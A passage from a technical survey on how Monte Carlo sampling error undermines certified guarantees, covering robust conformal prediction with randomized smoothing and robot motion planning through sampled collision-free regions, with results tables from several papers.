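That argument needs the exact average over all possible noise, but a computer can average only a finite number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the original guarantee ignores the resulting Monte Carlo error. This is hard to fix directly because the threshold depends on every calibration image. If 10,000 averages each have an independent 99.9 percent chance of lying within their error bounds, the chance that all of them do is 0.0045 percent.

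Yan and colleagues avoid bounding all these errors by treating the estimated average as the score itself. The estimates for the calibration images and the clean test image are independent and follow the same distribution, so ordinary conformal prediction applies to them without any correction. The proof then needs error bounds only for the test image:

1. The clean image's exact average is at most b above its estimate, except with probability β.
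2. Smoothing limits how much higher the altered image's exact average can be.
3. The altered image's estimate is at most b above its exact average, again except with probability β.
4. Calibrating at 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α pays for the two possible failures.

Here b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for N noisy copies, by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of numbers between 0 and 1. With 256 copies and β = 0.001, b is about 0.116. The proof adds b twice, and no score can exceed 1, so at r/σ = 0.5 any calibrated threshold above about 0.64 puts every label on the list. This happened on all three image collections they tested. The target coverage was 90 percent, and the average list lengths were:

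| Image collection | Labels | Original method | Corrected | Corrected, with reshaped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.1 | 10 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 14.3 | 100 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 16.6 | 1,000 | 59.1 |

The original lists still contained the true label for more than 93 percent of attacked images, so the attack did not show that their coverage was too low, but their guarantee was unproven. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same account of the missing error bound and notes that the corrected method often lists every label.

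To obtain the last column, Yan and colleagues ranked each score against 500 separate images and applied a steep S-shaped function. This pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, so fewer lie near the threshold and raising it admits fewer labels. On ImageNet, they also needed a tighter error bound than Hoeffding's. Increasing the number of noisy copies also helps. On CIFAR-10, going from 256 to 4,096 reduced the average list from 2.29 to 1.82 labels.

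### Smaller lists from fewer samples

A natural next step after pushing scores towards 0 and 1 is to make them exactly 0 or 1. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) does this by counting how many noisy copies give a label a score above a threshold τ, where a higher score means a better fit. The method sets τ so that, for most calibration images, the true label passes on at least a fixed share of copies, such as 60 percent. With r/σ = 0.5, an adversary can reduce 60 percent to no less than 40 percent. The list for a test image therefore includes every label that passes on at least 40 percent of copies, with an allowance for sampling error.

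The calculation from 60 to 40 percent is the single binary certificate. It is the same for every image, whereas earlier methods computed a separate bound for each calibration or test image. Counting passes also allows a tighter error bound, because each copy now has only two possible outcomes, pass or fail. That bound, the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes from the same binomial tail inversion as the holdout test.

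Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared their method with CAS, a 2024 method that uses the whole distribution of noisy scores. On CIFAR-10, with 90 percent coverage, σ = 0.25 and 2,000 noisy copies per image, the average lists were:

| Size of alteration r | CAS | Single certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.18 labels | 1.95 labels |
| 0.25 | 2.79 labels | 2.39 labels |
| 0.50 | 7.82 labels | 3.48 labels |

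The new method kept the lists short with only about 150 copies, while the lists from CAS grew sharply with fewer than 2,000 copies. On ImageNet, CAS listed every label at 90 percent coverage even with 2,000 copies.

The paper allows a failure probability η for Monte Carlo error and divides it equally among n calibration images and k labels. This is valid but more conservative than necessary. Coverage depends only on the true label, so the bounds for the other k − 1 labels can fail without invalidating the guarantee, and dividing η by n + 1 would be enough. With 200 calibration images and 1,000 labels, η would be divided by 201 instead of 1,200.

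Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy per image. They apply the certificate to the conformal procedure as a whole instead of to individual scores. For example, with Gaussian noise, suppose an engineer calibrates the procedure so that the list for a noisy clean image contains the true label with probability 0.963, averaged over images and noise. At r/σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula then guarantees a probability of at least 0.90 after any allowed alteration. The formula applies to an average over images because its lower limit is a convex function of q.

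This version doesn't estimate an average score, so there is no Monte Carlo error to correct. The guarantee's probability already accounts for the noise in the single copy. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that this version produces smaller lists than methods that use about 100 copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) extends the single-sample idea from prediction sets to proxy certificates.

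All of these guarantees hold on average over possible calibration sets. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which certifies controllers whose behaviour changes after calibration, also accounts for the particular calibration set the engineer drew. It lowers α by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) before choosing the threshold, then raises the threshold by a limit on how much the behaviour change can affect the scores. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, α falls to 0.024, so the engineer can drop only 24 scores, whereas the exact binomial sum from earlier would allow about 60.

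### Planning through sampled free space

Some robot motion planners use a library of convex regions of joint positions that are supposed to be free of collisions, and look for the shortest path that stays inside them. A region that is too small may block a useful path. A region that is too large is unsafe because the robot can hit an obstacle, whereas a neuron's interval is unsafe when it is too small.

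A common generator accepts a region if M random positions inside it are all free of collisions. If more than a fraction ε of the region is in collision, the generator still accepts it with probability at most (1 − ε)^M. The default settings are ε = 0.01 and a limit of δ = 0.05 on this probability, which require 300 samples.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets*, tested a planner that treats sampled regions as exact. Their library had 219 regions for a two-armed robot with 14 joint angles, and the generator had admitted some of the regions before their tests finished. In the overlaps between regions, where paths cross from one to the next, 64 of 2,000 random positions (3.2 percent) collided. Yet 18 of the 29 paths the planner returned for picking and placing objects went through the shelves. The median penetration depth was 39 millimetres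 and the maximum was 91.

The planner does so badly because it looks for the shortest path instead of choosing positions at random, and short paths tend to run close to obstacles, where the undetected collisions are. If the undetected collisions make a shortcut possible, every optimal path in the model collides. High dimension makes this worse, because about half the volume of a 14-dimensional convex region lies in its outer 5 percent. In simulations, the planner's paths began to collide when the arm had three joints, while random samples from the overlaps contained no collisions until the arm had more than five.

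Xie and Alanwar tried three ways of making the library safer:

| Change | Effect on collisions | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter test, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 | Not reported | 47 of 222 starting points gave an accepted region, and no regions overlapped |
| Algebraic proof that each region is free | None in 3,995 samples | Regions covered 33 percent of free space, against 83 percent with sampling |
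| Shrinking every region by up to 0.10 radians | Fell from 3.39 to 2.11 percent of samples | Connected test queries fell from 16 to 10 |

The default library had 2,757 overlaps, so the stricter test removed every route from one region to another. The uniform margin made the library less useful and did not make it safe. The algebraic method took 17 times as long to generate its regions, on a problem with only two dimensions. Even with 2.7 times as many starting points, its regions formed seven disconnected groups, and the method answered none of the 30 queries.

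Xie and Alanwar therefore left the library unchanged and checked each path before returning it. At any position, a distance calculation gives the clearance φ between the robot and the nearest obstacle. If the clearance has Lipschitz constant L, every position within φ/L is free. The checker moves forward by that distance, measures the clearance again, and repeats until it reaches the end. These free regions overlap, so they cover the whole path, including the positions between measurements. Xie and Alanwar calculated L as about 3.4 and used 6.0 to leave a safety margin.

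When a path fails the check, the new planner tries a small detour or another route. It returned 15 certified paths and refused the other 14 queries. Other runs found certified paths for 13 of the refused queries, so most refusals did not mean that no safe path existed. The original planner returned 21 paths that failed the same check, including the 18 that collided. The new planner took a median of 0.11 seconds to find its first certified path, while the original took 1.59 seconds to find its first unchecked path.

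### Following the error budget

To check a certificate of this kind, a reader can list every sampled quantity that the proof treats as exact and work out which direction of error is unsafe. The next step is to multiply the failure probability of each by the number of times the method relies on it:

| Method | Unsafe error | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| PT-LiRPA | A neuron's interval is too short | Both ends of every interval, in every part of the region and at every radius tried |
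| Smoothed prediction sets | The estimates leave out the true label | Every noisy average that the proof treats as exact |
| Planning with sampled regions | A region contains collisions | Every region in the library, including those whose test did not finish |

For the robot's library, δ = 0.05 for each of 219 regions means that about 11 could exceed the permitted share of collisions, even if every test had finished. Even a small total failure probability would not rule out collisions, because each region may still contain some. A guarantee that covers most of a region is useful if the point is chosen at random, but an adversary or an optimiser may choose a point from the part it doesn't cover.

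Sampling does not add to the error budget if it only produces a candidate answer that an exact method then checks, as in the path checker. Marzari and colleagues describe an earlier neural-network verifier that similarly uses sampled intervals to estimate each neuron's range but combines them with safe outer intervals, so its final bounds hold with certainty.
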